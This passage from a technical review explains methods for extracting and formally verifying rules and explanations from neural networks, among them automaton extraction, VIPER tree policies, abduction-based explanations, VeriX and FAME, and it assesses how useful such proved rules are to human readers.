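The search for counterexamples worked much better than random testing on two networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses. Within 400 seconds, it led to automata that agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings and handled eight levels of nesting. The automata from random testing agreed with the networks on 87% and 94% of the strings and handled two and three levels, respectively.

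Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The program found within seconds that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the program failed to describe the network. The last complete automaton it built had 134 states and classified the training strings only slightly better than chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

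### Proving something about the tree instead

A tree is easier to verify than a network, so another approach is to extract a tree, verify it and use it in place of the network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama did this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) for networks that control a system, such as the paddle in a video game. Their algorithm, VIPER, lets the current tree control the system, records the action the network would output in each situation, and trains the next tree on all the data so far. The data therefore include situations that the tree's actions lead to, whereas Craven had tested his elevator tree only while the network was in control.

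VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm. In the game Pong, it matched the network's perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while a similar method without these weights needed 7,967.

For a simplified Pong without an opponent, the tree had 31 nodes and also played perfectly in tests. A solver then checked whether the tree could ever lose and found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, and the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one test at the top, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took just under five seconds.

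This proof doesn't apply to the network, because the solver's constraints describe only the game and the tree. The tree and the network can both play perfectly in tests and still choose different actions in some situations. For instance, the original tree's counterexample was not a counterexample for the network, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had others. Extending the proof to the network would require proving that the network takes the tree's action in every situation that matters, which means proving a rule for each leaf. This step is unnecessary if the tree replaces the network.

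In 2018, checking a tree was much faster than checking a network. For the full game, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far a situation could change before the tree chose a different action, which took under three seconds per situation. On a network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the same situations and ran for an hour on the fifth without an answer.

### Formal explanations of one input

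A proof about the network itself is easier to get if the rule only has to explain one classification. A formal explanation is a set of the input's features whose values guarantee the class, whatever values the other features take. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, compute one by fixing all features at their values, then trying to free them one at a time. A feature stays free if a solver proves that the class can't change, and is fixed again if the solver finds a counterexample. With *n* features, this takes *n* calls to the solver.

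Craven's five-feature perceptron, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, illustrates the procedure. Suppose *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are true and the other two features are false, so the perceptron predicts class 1. If the program tries to free the features in order from *x*₁ to *x*₅, it can free *x*₂ and *x*₄, leaving the explanation "*x*₁, *x*₃, not *x*₅". In the reverse order, it can free *x*₅ and *x*₄, leaving "*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃". Both explanations are among the perceptron's three most general rules.

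The order in which features are freed can also change the length of the explanation. If the class is "*a*, or both *b* and *c*" and all three are true, freeing *a* first leaves *b* and *c* as the explanation, while freeing *b* first leaves only *a*. No single feature can be dropped from either explanation, but only the second is as short as possible. Finding the shortest explanation may take exponentially many solver calls.

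Thrun's outward search also starts from one input, but it widens each interval gradually. A formal explanation either fixes a feature at its exact value or frees it completely, which works well for yes-or-no features and badly for continuous ones. For the two-input network above, the only explanation for the input (0.7, 0.7) is "*x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = 0.7", because freeing either feature allows class 0. That rule covers a single point, while Thrun's search can reach a box covering 36% of the square. But Ignatiev and colleagues use an exact solver, so they keep a feature only when a counterexample exists, not just because a proof failed.

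Ignatiev and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units on 12 data sets with 9 to 32 features. An explanation usually took less than a second to compute and contained 60.5% of the features on average. They could also compute the shortest explanations for nine of the data sets, but this lowered the average for those nine only from about 58% to 53%. For networks that tell two handwritten digits apart, explanations took 53 seconds and contained about 500 of the 784 pixels, or 64%.

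### Small changes and larger networks

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) makes the proofs easier by letting the freed features change only slightly, for example by up to 5% of a pixel's range. The program frees pixels in order, starting with those that affect the network's confidence least. For each pixel that stays fixed, it gives a counterexample, a slightly changed image that the network classifies differently.

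On handwritten digits, this order gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order, and took about 175 seconds per image. Wu and colleagues then replaced their exact verifier with DeepPoly, which is faster but sometimes gives no answer. When it gives none, the program keeps the pixel fixed, so the guarantee still holds, but the average explanation grew to 331 pixels. With DeepPoly they could handle networks with 50,960 and 106,416 ReLUs, which took about half an hour and almost two and a half hours per image, respectively.

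Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a method that looks for a sufficient part of an image by sampling. They kept the part that Anchors chose and pasted 1,000 other images behind it, one at a time. Only 37 of 100 explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs remained sufficient with every replacement. This shows how easily a sampled explanation can fail, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two methods. They give VeriX a score of 100% because of its proofs, which cover changes of at most 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs, much smaller than a completely different background.

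Testing one feature after another is slow, but a program can't simply test all features separately and free every one that passes. If the class is "*a* or *b*" and both are true, it can free either one but not both. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, get around this with CROWN's linear bounds. For each competing class *i*, the bounds limit how far its score can exceed that of the right class. Write *b*ᵢ for the limit at the original input and *c*ᵢⱼ for the most that freeing feature *j* can add. The program can free a whole set of features *A* at once if, for every competing class:

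*b*ᵢ + Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ ≤ 0, summed over the features in *A*

If *b*ᵢ is −5 and three features can add 1, 2 and 3, any two can be free together but not all three. FAME then calculates new bounds with fewer features left to vary and repeats the step.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME on a laptop processor with VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024). The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the time it took:

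| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, bounds only | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks, and 25 times as fast on the last. Boumazouza and colleagues write that its explanations are consistently smaller, but those for the fully connected traffic-sign network were about 6% larger. They also report the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network.

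Another way to save time is to run the proofs on a smaller network. A guarantee about an ordinary surrogate may not hold for the original, so Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, construct the smaller network so that any explanation sufficient for it is provably sufficient for the original. The smaller network is a certified surrogate only in this limited sense, and it is still a neural network rather than a description people can read.

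### Are proved rules any use to a reader?

Craven thought VIA's rules were often too specific, and the newer results give that objection some support. Few people could learn much from a list of 322 features. An explanation's length also depends on how much change the proof allows. For one digit in Wu and colleagues' experiments, every pixel could vary by 1% without changing the class, so the explanation was empty. As the limit increased, more pixels had to be fixed. Verified trees can also be too long. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people can trace which rules led one of VIPER's deep trees to an action, but they can't work through the tree's computations themselves.

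Short proved rules exist for some problems, such as Thrun's two-condition rule for the robot arm. VIPER balanced a pole on a moving cart with a tree of three nodes, although the safety proof covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the motion. On congressional voting records with 16 votes each, Ignatiev and colleagues' explanations contained 4.6 votes on average.

A long list of pixels can also be easy to understand when shown as a picture. VeriX's explanations for traffic signs mostly picked out the contents of the sign, such as the arrow in "keep right". For digits they included scattered background pixels, because white pixels there could turn the digit into another. Such a picture can show that the network relies on what is absent from the image. But a correct explanation can be unhelpful if the program frees the pixels in an arbitrary order. When Ignatiev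 and colleagues started at the top left, the explanations kept mainly the bottom of the image, and they admit that this gives no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit.

Short explanations can also mislead by leaving out inputs that matter. "*x*₁, *x*₃, not *x*₅" is a valid explanation for the perceptron, but it omits *x*₂, which has the same weight as *x*₃ and appears in the other explanation of the same input. A reader might wrongly conclude that *x*₂ doesn't matter. Ignatiev and colleagues' method can list several explanations for one input, which makes this mistake less likely but gives the reader more to work through.
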